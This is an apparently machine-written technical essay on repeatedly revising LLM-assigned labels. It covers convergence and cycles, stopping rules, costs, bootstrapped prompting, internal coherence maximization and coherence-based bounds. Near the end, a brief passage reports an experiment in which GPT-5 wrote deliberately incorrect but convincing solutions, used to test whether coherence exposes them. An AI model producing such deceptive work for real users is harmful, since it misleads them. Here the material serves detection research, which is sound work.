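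The argument shows that the run stops, but not that it stops at the highest-scoring labels. From (+ − − − −), with a score of 7, flipping item 2 alone lowers the score to 6 and flipping item 3 alone lowers it to 5. Flipping both would raise it to 10, but one-by-one updates can't flip two items together. Hopfield networks have the same problem on a larger scale. A network that stores several patterns can settle into a state where each unit takes the majority value from three of them, and this state matches each of the three in only about 75% of the units.

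"Best" here means the highest score, which may not be the most accurate. If item 1 is the only real check in the row, the labelling that scores 7 is completely correct and the one that scores 10 has two errors.

The proof fails for all-at-once updates because two neighbours can each make a change that would help if the other kept its label. In the first revision pass, flipping items 2 and 3 separately would have added 5 and 2 to the score. Flipping both added only 1, and in the next pass the score fell from 6 to 5. Even so, with symmetric influence, all-at-once updates end in either a fixed point or a cycle of two labellings, a classical result restated in *Dynamical stability of threshold networks over undirected signed graphs* (Goles, Montealegre and colleagues, 2023).

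One way to see why is to imagine two copies of the text, where each item's neighbours are in the other copy. Updating all the items at once is the same as updating the two copies in turn. No item has a neighbour in its own copy, so updating a whole copy at once gives the same result as updating its items one by one. The one-by-one proof therefore applies, and the pair of copies must settle. But the copies can settle on different labels, and the run then alternates between the two sets of labels.

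Other schedules can do worse. Goles and colleagues point to networks in which updating certain groups of items in a fixed, repeating order produces cycles whose length grows faster than any power of the number of items. The odd-and-even blocks described above avoid this in the five-item example because updating them is equivalent to updating the items one by one.

The result also depends on how ties and near-ties are handled, including whether an item's own label counts when it is revised. In the five-item rule, if the item's current label counts with a weight of 1.5, the same as a neighbour's, all three schedules settle at (+ + + − −). The extra weight breaks the cycle because items 2 and 3 no longer simply copy each other. With a weight above 2.5, though, no label ever changes, and the "fixed point" is just the output of the first pass.

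### Why an LLM has no such guarantee

For an LLM, the counterpart of the total score would be a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete set of labels. If the model always gave each item its most probable label under one such distribution, given the other labels, every flip would make the whole set more probable, as in Besag's algorithm. But an LLM answers a separate prompt for each item, and its answers need not be consistent with any single joint distribution.

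*CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example with two words, each either "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that the second word is "yes", and 0.9 that the first is "yes" if the second is. The probability that both are "yes" is then 0.81. Asked in the opposite order, the same model might give 0.1 that the first word is "yes", and 0.1 that the second is "yes" if the first is, which makes the probability of both 0.01. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but no joint distribution is consistent with all four.

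This is closely related to symmetric influence. Take two neighbouring items and hold everything else constant. Changing item j's label from − to + shifts the log-odds that item i is +, and changing item i's label shifts the log-odds for item j. If a joint distribution P exists, both shifts must equal

log [ P(+,+) P(−,−) / ( P(+,−) P(−,+) ) ]

and are therefore the same size. In the running example, suppose that labelling sentence 59 ("That seems correct.") as "checking" raises the model's probability for "checking" at sentence 58 from 50% to 80%, a shift of 1.39. Suppose the same change at sentence 58 raises the probability at sentence 59 only from 50% to 60%, a shift of 0.41. These invented figures are quite plausible, since a verdict reveals a lot about the calculation before it. But they rule out a joint distribution, and the convergence proof along with it.

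*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap between the two shifts in five masked language models, which are trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Across 300 pairs of word substitutions per model, the average gap was between 0.64 and 0.80, so the two shifts typically disagreed by a factor of about two in the odds. Larger versions of the same models were no more consistent.

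Their control was GPT-2, an early model that predicts text from left to right, and its gap was exactly zero. It had to be zero because the researchers calculated it from the probabilities of whole passages, which belong to one joint distribution by definition. The result therefore doesn't show that current LLMs, which also generate text from left to right, would have no gap when revising labels. A revision pass doesn't compute whole-passage probabilities. It gives the model a different prompt for each item, with the neighbours arranged around that item, and the answers needn't match the probabilities that the model would give to any one passage.

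An analyst could measure the gap for a revision prompt with four calls per pair of neighbours if the model's label probabilities are available and the prompt hides the item's own label. This would be worth doing on a small sample before assuming that labels revised one at a time will stop changing.

Unequal influence can keep labels changing forever, even when they are updated one at a time. Suppose item 1 always takes the label of item 2, while item 2 always takes the opposite of item 1's. Starting from (+ +), the first pass gives (+ −), the second gives (− +), and the third returns to (+ −), so the labels never settle. Unequal influence causes this problem only when the influences form a loop. If labels influence only later sentences, a single left-to-right pass settles them all, because no label depends on one that comes after it.

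*Efficient event-driven retrieval in high-capacity kernel Hopfield networks* (2026) describes the usual pattern in networks without the guarantee: updating everything at once can lead to cycles of various lengths, while updating one unit at a time in random order tends to reach a fixed point. Updating labels one at a time or in blocks is probably safer for an LLM too, but this expectation comes from much simpler systems.

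### What sampling does to a fixed point

So far the rule has always produced the same label for the same input. But an LLM normally picks its answer at random, weighted by probability, so a sentence it has a 70% chance of labeling "checking" will get another label in about three passes out of ten, even if nothing around it changes.

Gibbs sampling, a statistical method, uses this kind of randomness deliberately. A program visits the variables one at a time and redraws each from its probabilities given the current values of the others. The values keep changing, but over a long run the share of time spent on each combination settles. If the probabilities all come from one joint distribution, the shares converge to that distribution.

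*Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization* (Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues, 2000) covers a case much closer to revision passes. In a dependency network, each variable has its own model, which predicts it from other variables. The researchers trained these models separately, so the models usually didn't fit any single joint distribution. Their companion paper, *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, posted online in 2013, includes a proof that Gibbs sampling still settles to a unique set of long-run shares, as long as no value has a probability of zero.

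With inconsistent models, however, those shares depend on the visiting order. In the paper's example, the model for X depends on Y, but the model for Y ignores X. If the program redraws Y and then X, each new X is based on the Y recorded with it, so the two are related. If it redraws X first, the new Y replaces the one X was based on, and the recorded pair shows no relation. But the paper also cites a result by Reimar Hofmann that models only slightly inconsistent with a true distribution give long-run shares close to it.

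Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) apply this to LLMs in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*. Their procedure picks a variable at random, lists the others with their current values in a random order, and has the model generate a new value. The long-run shares exist and are unique, but the researchers describe them as a compromise among the model's separate answers, and note that updating the variables in a fixed order may produce a different compromise.

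The analyst can therefore also finish a noisy run by discarding the early passes, letting the run continue, and recording how often each item receives each label. These counts distinguish a sentence labelled "checking" in 95 of 100 passes from one labelled "checking" in 55, which could look identical in a single final set of labels. Running 100 passes is expensive and may still not be enough. When Sana and colleagues repeatedly redrew the words of a sentence with BERT, a masked language model, for 10,000 steps, the text stayed close to one configuration for hundreds or thousands of steps before moving on. Someone watching only one of those stretches would think the process had converged. When the researchers filled 90 of 100 positions with exclamation marks, the next step was expected to add more in all 200 arrangements they tried.

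A cheaper remedy for noise is to store every prompt with its answer and reuse that answer whenever the identical prompt comes up again. Because the same prompt then always gets the same answer, and there are only finitely many sets of labels, any run with a fixed schedule must end in a fixed point or a cycle. Setting the model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words) to zero has a similar aim, but hosted models can still give different answers to the same prompt. Storing answers keeps whichever one the model gave first, so it doesn't make a doubtful label any more certain.

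### Comparing the stopping rules

| Rule | The run ends when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | a whole pass changes nothing | cycles and noise can prevent it |
| Few flips | the number of flips falls below a threshold | it can cut off a slow correction |
| Cap | the run reaches a set number of passes | the labels may still be changing |
| Model's declaration | the model reports no remaining errors | it relies on the model's judgement of its own work |
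| Stable majority | most of several parallel answers stay the same over several rounds | it needs many more calls |

Stopping when there are no flips is the only one of these rules that identifies a fixed point, and it works well for small sets with stored answers. With fresh sampling, it soon becomes unrealistic as the set grows. If the labels have settled but each item still has a 1% chance of a random flip in every pass, the chance of a pass with no flips is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, for 200 items and about 0.004% for 1,000. A run that does stop under these conditions stops by luck, and its labels are no better than those of the previous pass.

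A threshold on the number of flips allows for this. To set it, the analyst can run the same revision pass twice from the same starting labels and count the differences. If three labels in 200 differ, a pass with three flips is within normal variation. But a small number of flips isn't always noise. In the idealised run on sentences 50 to 58, no pass changed more than two labels. A threshold of three would have ended the run after the first revision pass, with seven of the nine labels still to correct. The location of the flips can help distinguish noise from real change. If the same few items flip back and forth, that suggests noise or a cycle, while flips that move along the text from pass to pass suggest a change that is still spreading.

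Every run needs a cap on the number of rounds, and some published methods use no other stopping rule. *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) uses bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which relabels every item for a fixed number of rounds, with the model's previous labels for other items as worked examples. It used two rounds with GPT-4o on a set of 1,000 images. Because the method draws new examples at random for every prompt, there is no reason to expect the labels to stop changing, so a cap is the natural choice. Work on correcting graph labels has also typically needed only two to four rounds.

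For text, those small numbers are only a rough guide. When neighbours are adjacent sentences and all items update at once, a change moves one sentence per pass, so a cap of two passes would stop it two sentences from its source. If the run is in a cycle, the result also depends on where the cap happens to fall. In the five-item example, a cap of nine passes gives (+ + − − −), while a cap of ten returns the labels from the first pass.

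### Letting the model decide it is finished

*LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM for semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom in a sentence. The model first marks the verbs and other words that express an action or state, then labels the phrases that go with each one. After each stage, it receives its own output and a request to look for errors. It either lists errors and gives a corrected version, or replies "Stop checking." The loop ends at that reply or after a maximum of N rounds.

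Removing self-correction lowered the system's F1 score, which balances missed labels against spurious ones, by about 1.3 points on each of two benchmarks. The best limit on the number of rounds, N, was 1 on two datasets and 2 on the third, and performance declined when N was too large. A higher limit would have done no harm if the model had reliably stopped at the right moment. The researchers suggest that some of the errors it reported weren't real, so that extra rounds moved the output further from the right answer.

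Li, Chen and colleagues had also fine-tuned those models on the task, including on examples of correcting errors identified from the gold labels. An ordinary LLM with a revision prompt has no such training in when to stop. The fine-tuned models also saw only their own earlier answer for the same sentence, not any neighbouring items. In revision passes, the decision to keep or change each label already contains the useful part of a declaration that the work is finished. Also asking whether the whole set is finished would probably add a less reliable judgement, with no obvious need for it.

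### Waiting for a stable majority

*Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a stopping rule based on agreement over time. The task was to find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, or to report that every step is right.

1. Five copies of a model, called verifiers, each examine the solution separately.
2. In the next round, each verifier receives its own previous answer and reasoning, and checks the solution again. The verifiers never see one another's answers. The prompt attributes the earlier answer to a "first verifier" who may be wrong.
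3. After every round, the program finds the most common answer and the share of verifiers that support it.
4. The run stops when the most common answer has stayed the same for q rounds in a row and its support has not fallen during them. The main experiments used q = 3, with a cap of ten rounds.

The run stops if three, four and then four of the five verifiers support the same step in successive rounds, but continues if the numbers are four, three and four. The researchers call the second condition "growing consensus", but constant support also meets it, so the run also ends if a bare majority of three supports the step in every round.

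The table gives results on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 problems. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. In the debate method, the verifiers read each other's answers and then answer again.

| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Debate | Temporal Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
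| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |

Temporal Consistency came first with every model, and by a wide margin with the two small reasoning models. All of these models are now old, and with the strongest, GPT-4o, Temporal Consistency beat debate by only 2.3 points.

The methods also use different numbers of calls. A vote takes five and the debate takes ten. With q = 3, Temporal Consistency can't stop before the third round, so it takes between 15 and 50. A vote of 15 or more calls would have shown how much of the gain came from asking more often, but Guo and colleagues didn't report one.

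The same doubt applies to the stopping rule. For the Llama-based model, F1 rose steadily from 48.9 with no rechecking to 67.2 with q = 3, and the researchers conclude that stability over time is a good sign of correctness. But a larger q also forces more rounds of checking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of waiting for stability from the effect of checking again. Running exactly three rounds on every problem would have been a useful control.

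Each verifier rechecked its own answer about a single solution, and no labels passed between problems. To use the rule with revision passes, the analyst would have to keep the parallel answers separate. One way is to run the procedure five times, each with its own first pass and its own current labels, and compare the five sets of labels after every pass. An item counts as settled when its majority label has lasted three passes without losing support. A simpler way is to do a single run and take a vote of five on each keep-or-change decision, but then all five voters see the winning label in the prompts for neighbouring items, so their answers are no longer separate. Neither version seems to have been tested.

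### Catching cycles

Saving the complete set of labels after every pass and comparing each new set with all the saved ones will reveal a cycle. If the answers are stored and the schedule is fixed, a match proves that the run will repeat forever. A match with the previous pass means the run has reached a fixed point, and a match with the pass before that means it has reached a two-cycle like the one in the five-item example.

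When the answers are noisy, a single random label change prevents an exact match with an earlier pass. The analyst can instead count how many labels differ from the previous pass and how many from two passes ago. If 20 labels differ from the previous pass but only three differ from two passes ago, about 20 items are alternating between labels.

Once a cycle appears, further passes on the same schedule are useless. Switching to one-by-one or block updates will often end the cycle, and only the alternating items and their neighbours need further calls. It is worth running the updates in both directions, since this can reveal items whose labels the evidence doesn't settle. In the five-item example, left-to-right and right-to-left updates disagree on exactly those items, 2 and 3. Such items are good candidates for a human to label. If there are too many, going back to their first-pass labels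 at least avoids a result that depends on the schedule.

### The cost in model calls

With n items and T revision passes, a run takes n(1 + T) calls, including the first pass. If the trace in the running example had 200 sentences, the idealised run would need 200 calls for the first pass and 1,200 for its six revision passes.

Most of those calls repeat a question the model has already answered. An item's prompt changes only if its own label or a neighbour's has flipped since the model last labelled it, so storing the answers makes it possible to skip items whose prompts haven't changed. In the idealised run, the first revision pass still needs all 200 calls. It flips sentences 50 and 58, so the second pass needs only six calls, for those two sentences and the ones on either side of each. The remaining passes need 6, 6, 5 and 3. The total falls from 1,400 calls to 426, and the final labels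 are the same.

Skipping also affects which stopping rules are practical. After the first revision pass, the number of calls depends on the number of flips and no longer on the length of the text, so continuing until nothing flips takes only slightly more calls than stopping early. Five separate runs with a stable-majority rule would take about 2,130 calls if each went like this one, compared with 7,000 without skipping.

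The waiting time depends more on the schedule. If a call takes two seconds, a one-by-one pass over 200 sentences takes nearly seven minutes. Odd-and-even blocks take about four seconds if the provider allows 100 calls at once.

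## What repeated passes do for accuracy and coherence

The largest reported gains come from models that start with low accuracy. A base model is trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. With its own earlier labels in the prompt, its accuracy can rise from near chance to almost the level it reaches with gold examples. GPT-4o gained only one to three percentage points from the same method. On some tasks, random labels in the prompt produced much of the same improvement.

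### Feeding labels back as examples

The most similar method with strong results is bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which Gadetsky and colleagues tested on 13 language tasks with the base model Llama-3.1-8B. The main experiments used five rounds. In each round, the model labelled every item five times, each time with a new random draw of examples in which every label appeared equally often. The majority answer became the item's new label.

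Apart from the voting, this is a revision pass that updates all items at once, uses random neighbours and leaves each item's own label out of the prompt. The evaluation is different, though. For most tasks, the model revised its labels on 2,000 items, then used those items as examples while labelling 1,000 new ones. The accuracy figures are for the new items, so they measure how useful the revised labels were as examples rather than how many were right.

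| Task | Number of labels | No examples | Own labels as examples | Gold examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (sentiment of product reviews) | 2 | 65.5% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| DBPedia (topic of encyclopaedia articles) | 14 | 72.4% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 3 | 34.3% | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 42.7% | 59.0% | 72.3% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective sentence) | 2 | 42.9% | 74.2% | 89.2% |
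| Average of all 13 tasks | | 60.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% |

On average, using the model's own labels closed 85% of the gap in score between no examples and gold examples. The scores came within two points of those with gold examples on ten tasks, but not on TREC, SUBJ or QNLI. On QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, the model scored 67.4% with its own labels and 74.5% with gold examples.

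On SUBJ, the model started below the 50% it would get by guessing. The prompt contained the sentence, followed by "The sentence is" and a label, with no definition of either label. Gold examples make up for missing definitions by showing how the labels differ. The model's own labels can do that only to the extent that they are right. But the model can recover from a poor start. On MNLI, it began at chance and ended within a point of its accuracy with gold examples. With written definitions in the revision prompt, the model would presumably start higher on all these tasks and have less to gain.

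The classes were also the same size in every dataset, and the researchers balanced the examples in each prompt to help prevent biased predictions. In a reasoning trace where 60% of the sentences are calculation, the classes are unequal, and the examples can't be balanced because each sentence has fixed neighbours.

Coherence rose along with accuracy, which came close to its best level after only a few rounds. Gadetsky and colleagues measured coherence as the average log-probability of a label, given a random series of other items with their labels. This measure has a known flaw. A model gives an answer a higher probability when that answer has just appeared many times, so a set in which every item has the same label can score very well. To prevent this, the researchers had to add a penalty in a second version of the method, which changes the model's parameters.

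The method also works on questions with no fixed list of answers if the examples include the model's reasoning. On the GSM8K word problems, Llama-3.1-8B went from 42.5% to 52.8%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 52.2% to 91.4%, slightly above the 89.9% it reached with gold examples. Qwen could probably already solve most of the problems but needed examples to do so, since a model's own solutions are unlikely to teach it that much arithmetic. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama improved from 23.7% to 33.1%, but Qwen fell from 37.3% to 36.4%, and gold examples raised it only to 38.7%.

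GPT-4o's gains were much smaller. When sorting images into 100 classes, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.0%; with gold examples, it reached 79.5%. On two sets of university-level questions about images, its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.6% (MMMU) and from 54.7% to 55.5% (MMMU-Pro). These two results are the closest to revision passes in one respect, because the model had no separate set of examples and the researchers measured accuracy on the questions whose answers it had revised.

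Some small models got worse. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on movie-review sentiment fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, and even gold examples lowered it to 61.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a model should gain from its own labels if it gains from gold ones. Before starting a run, an analyst can test whether adding a few gold-labelled examples to the prompt improves accuracy. If it doesn't, the model's own labels probably won't help either.

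### Searching for labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization supplies what an ordinary revision prompt lacks, a total score for the whole set of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it to train models without human labels. Its main part is mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items )

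Here D is the set of labelled items, and yᵢ is the label of item xᵢ. To compute each term, a program puts the other items and their labels in the prompt as examples and reads the probability the model gives yᵢ. The score is high when the model can predict each label from the other labelled items.

The second part counts contradictions between pairs of labels. For instance, if two solutions to a problem give different answers, they can't both be correct. Let c be 1 if the labels of items i and j contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The contradiction count and the total score are then

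I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α is a weight, initially 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and the other compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The model's prior knowledge of what "harmless" means favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are more harmless, because those two labels fit a single concept the model already has.

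The search for a high score goes as follows:

1. Give random labels to eight randomly chosen items and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled items with a logical link to labelled ones get up to about 100 times the usual chance.
3. Give the item its most probable label, using all the other labelled items as examples.
4. Repair any new contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels and keeping the one with the highest U.
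5. If U has risen, keep the change. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T).
6. Lower T and return to step 2.

The separate repair step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. With α = 50, lowering the probability of one label by about 4% has the same effect.

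The temperature T controls how often the search accepts a worse score. It starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth step. A new label adds a negative term to P(D), so it raises the score only if it makes other labels easier to predict. If the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the label has no effect on the others, adding it lowers the score U by 5.3 points. The search would keep that label 59% of the time at the first step but 1.6% at the thousandth. Accepting some losses early helps the search escape from sets of labels that no single change can improve, which is where one-by-one updates got stuck in the five-item example.

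Starting with about eight labels is a compromise between starting with none and starting with a complete set. With none, the prompt doesn't show the model what the task is, and the model performs near chance. When Wen and colleagues started from a complete set, either random or from a first pass, the search often got stuck. They call this result preliminary and give no figures, but it matters because revision passes always start from a complete first pass. A likely reason the search gets stuck is that the prompt then contains so many wrong examples that correcting one changes very little.

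The quality of the first pass probably matters too. Without examples, these base models were close to chance, scoring about 48% when judging GSM8K solutions. For larger models and longer texts, Wen and colleagues used a variant that does start by labelling everything. It splits the items into groups, trains a model on all the groups but one, relabels the remaining group, and repeats this for each group. This closely resembles a revision pass, with training in place of a prompt.

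The table shows the accuracy of Llama models on new items after training on labels from three sources. The GPT-4o labels are majority votes over ten samples.

| Task | Labels from the search | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from people or the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (are these answers true?) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K (are these solutions correct?) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
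| Alpaca (which response is better?) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

On the first two tasks, the search nearly matched gold labels. On Alpaca it did better than human labels, but each of those came from one annotator, while the gold labels used for testing were majority votes of four. The TruthfulQA result is less convincing because the consistency rule for this dataset used the gold labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in their post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026). The rule identified which answers to a question had the same truth value, so labeling one easy answer could determine the labels of several hard ones.

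Wen and colleagues also used the larger-scale variant to train reward models, which score an assistant's responses. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs of responses, the reward model trained on Claude's own labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. On two difficult test sets, the reward model trained on human labels reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others stayed near chance. Coherence can draw out knowledge a model already has, but it seems less able to add to it.

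The method has two problems when used to label sentences in a trace. Anthropic notes that the original version doesn't work with long inputs, because the examples have to fit in the prompt, and that it can't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model, such as a private taste for poems about the sun. A rule that recalculation counts as "checking" may be such a concept, since it comes from a written definition and predicting the labels from one another wouldn't reveal it.

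### How much the labels themselves contribute

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which components of internal coherence maximization mattered, using the same datasets and the base models Llama-3.1-8B and 70B. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many gold examples, with 100% meaning the whole gap.

| Source of the labels | Share of the gap closed, labels used in prompts | Share closed, labels used for training |
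|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Two rounds of bootstrapping, with contradictions repaired | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The training column uses its own gap, between the untrained model and one trained on gold labels.

The first row is surprising because random labels contain no information about which items are true. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model's accuracy within a point of what it reached with gold examples. Such an example still shows the model the form of the task, including what the items look like and which words count as answers.

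Small formatting details had a surprisingly large effect on these models. The prompts in the original experiments ended with a stray space. In ordinary text, a number often follows such a space, so when the prompt contained no examples, the models tended to continue with digits instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space slightly improved accuracy for prompts without examples, and improved it more for prompts with random labels.

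On GSM8K, accuracy was about 51% with no examples, about 61% with four randomly labelled examples, and about 68% with 16 gold-labelled ones. Roughly 10 of the 17 points gained therefore came from the examples' format, and the other 7 depended on informative labels. Adding more gold examples raised accuracy, but adding more random ones didn't. Bootstrapping closed part of the remaining 7-point gap, but only after two rounds.

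Two other results suggest that the content of the labels matters. In the first, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Random labels made it significantly less accurate than no examples, whereas one round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold examples. The model was already about 75% accurate without examples, so it had little to learn about the format, and misleading labels could lower its accuracy. An LLM with clear instructions is probably in a similar position.

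Wen and colleagues randomly flipped gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as the labels from their search. The search's labels still made much better examples, which is evidence that coherence helps even when accuracy is held constant. They suggest that the errors in the search's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, so the examples still form a pattern it can follow. Those errors would then be hard for the same model to detect.

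Repairing contradictions between labels helped even when no labels were fed back into a prompt. In one test, the model labelled the training items once, without examples, and a program then made the labels consistent. For example, if two solutions to a problem gave different answers, only the one the model labelled with more confidence could stay "true". Training on the result nearly matched training on gold labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. The training did, however, go through the data several times, with new labels for each batch.

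Few rules of this kind apply to the sentences in a trace. One possible rule is that a sentence can be labeled "checking" only if an earlier sentence produced the result it checks. This would rule out "checking" for the first occurrence of an equation but wouldn't determine the label for the second.

Extra rounds added very little. Shrivastava and colleagues fed the model's first answers into prompts with eight examples, then used the new answers in prompts with 128 examples. Going beyond these two rounds, or adding more examples, improved accuracy by one or two points at most. Keeping only the most confident labels as examples helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two. The whole procedure took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 items, while internal coherence maximization took hours for 256, because every step has to recompute the probability of every label so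 far. (They also couldn't reproduce its published accuracy.)

None of their simplified methods aimed directly at mutual predictability, so they left that component untested. Bootstrapping probably raises mutual predictability anyway, since it chooses each label based on the others. The experiments therefore show that a method that uses less compute can do nearly as well as an explicit search for coherence, but they leave open whether coherence itself has an effect.

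The conditions were also favourable, because the classes were about equally common, every item had an objective answer, and no other feature of the text was more prominent than the one the researchers wanted. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 items, the benefit of gold labels rose by about ten points, but most of the unsupervised methods didn't improve at all. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make such methods look better than they would perform in practice.

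Before the first revision pass, an instruction-following model with a guidebook already has the set of labels and instructions for how to answer, which is most of what random labels can contribute. The gains of base models are therefore a poor guide to what revision will add. GPT-4o's gain of one to three points is a more realistic expectation, although it came from randomly chosen neighbours, and well-chosen ones might do better.

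A control can show whether the content of the neighbours' labels is helping in a particular run. The analyst does one revision pass as usual and another in which the neighbours keep their text but their labels are shuffled across the whole set. If both passes are equally accurate on gold-labelled items, the labels' content isn't helping. If the shuffled pass is less accurate, it needs comparing with a pass that shows only the neighbours' text, because the drop may only mean that the shuffled labels misled the model.

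### A theoretical case for coherence

There is also a mathematical argument that coherent labels should tend to be accurate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats coherence as a regulariser, a penalty that steers a method away from needlessly complicated solutions. Suppose an analyst has gold labels for N randomly drawn items and wants to label the whole set. A vast number of labellings agree with the gold labels but differ on the other items. The regulariser favours those with a short description, given what the model has already learned.

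To measure the length of the description, put the items in any order and add up

χ = Σₙ log₂ p( yₙ | xₙ, items 1 to n − 1 with their labels )

A label adds 0 to the coherence χ if the model gives it a probability of 1, and −1 if the model gives it a probability of one half. So χ is minus the number of bits needed to encode all the labels.

Mutual predictability is similar to χ, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones, which can make it circular. Suppose two labels always match, and their shared value is equally likely to be either of two options. Describing the pair takes one bit, so χ = −1. Mutual predictability is zero, the best possible score, because each label can be predicted from the other. Both measures favor agreement, but only χ includes a penalty for the first label, which no earlier label predicts.

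Let B be the number of bits needed to describe the true labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that the labelling with the best balance between matching the gold labels and having a short description has an accuracy of at least

1 − √[ (4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ]

with probability 1 − δ. The better the model predicts the true labels, the smaller B is and the stronger the guarantee. This is the mathematical reason to measure coherence with a well-trained model.

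In practice, the guarantee is very weak. If a trace has 200 sentences and the model typically gives each correct label a probability of 0.71 (about half a bit of log loss), then B = 100. To guarantee 80% accuracy with 95% confidence, N would have to be over 10,000, far more than the number of sentences. With 200 gold labels, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative.

The argument also depends on assumptions that revision passes don't meet:

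- The order of the items must not affect χ, so the model's answers must fit a single joint distribution. Qiu and colleagues accept that this is only approximately true when a model learns from examples in a prompt.
- The proof balances coherence against gold labels, but revision passes use none. The researchers suggest that the model's original training can take their place, but they offer this as a conjecture with an informal argument.
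- Their main theorem states that the best guarantee comes from the model closest to the true distribution of labels. It applies only when δ is extremely small, which in the 200-sentence example would mean far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Qiu and colleagues note that having the best lower bound in the theorem doesn't make coherence the best regulariser in practice, and they haven't compared it with other regularisers.

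Their experiments are more relevant to repeated passes. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered 100 GSM8K questions and then revised its answers over 40 rounds, with some of its current answers in the prompt as examples. In the best of four settings, each round used 25 answers as examples and regenerated the other 75. To keep the runs stable, the researchers generated half of the new answers, on average, with the original prompt instead of the current examples.

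Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, and that round came at around the twentieth on average. But finding the best round requires gold answers, and picking the highest of 40 noisy scores exaggerates the peak. An analyst without gold answers who ran all the rounds would have got 35.6% on average. On 200 new questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%, so the improvement extended beyond the questions that the model had revised.

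Another experiment compared coherence with direct judgement. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on request, incorrect but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one alone. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. Related items can therefore contain evidence that a weak model misses when it scores them separately. However, the deceptive solutions were written deliberately, and a model's ordinary labelling errors may not be detectable in the same way.

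### Handing the revision to a separate classifier

All these methods use the same model to produce and revise the labels. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) uses the LLM only for the first pass. A separate classifier then learns from the noisy labels, relabels all the items and trains again on the new labels, for five rounds.

The method works for tasks with two labels, and it corrects for the expected number of errors without identifying which labels are wrong. Suppose half of all items are truly positive. The LLM labels the items in pile A positive, but only 80% of them are. It labels the items in pile B negative, but 30% of them are positive. Ordinary training would treat everything in pile A as positive, including the 20% that isn't.

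The new method first computes the classifier's average loss, a measure of its error, on each pile as if every item there were positive. It then takes 0.7 times the loss on pile A and subtracts 0.2 times the loss on pile B. The true negatives make up 20% of A and 70% of B, so their contributions are 0.7 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.7, which cancel and leave only the loss on the true positives. A similar calculation gives the loss on the true negatives. With limited data, these differences can fall below zero, which makes the classifier more likely to fit noise, so the method adds a penalty when that happens.

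The weights depend on the real share of positives in each pile, which Asano and colleagues estimated from only 50 gold labels. An estimate from so few labels could easily be off by nine percentage points, yet the final accuracy was close to that of a version that used the exact shares.

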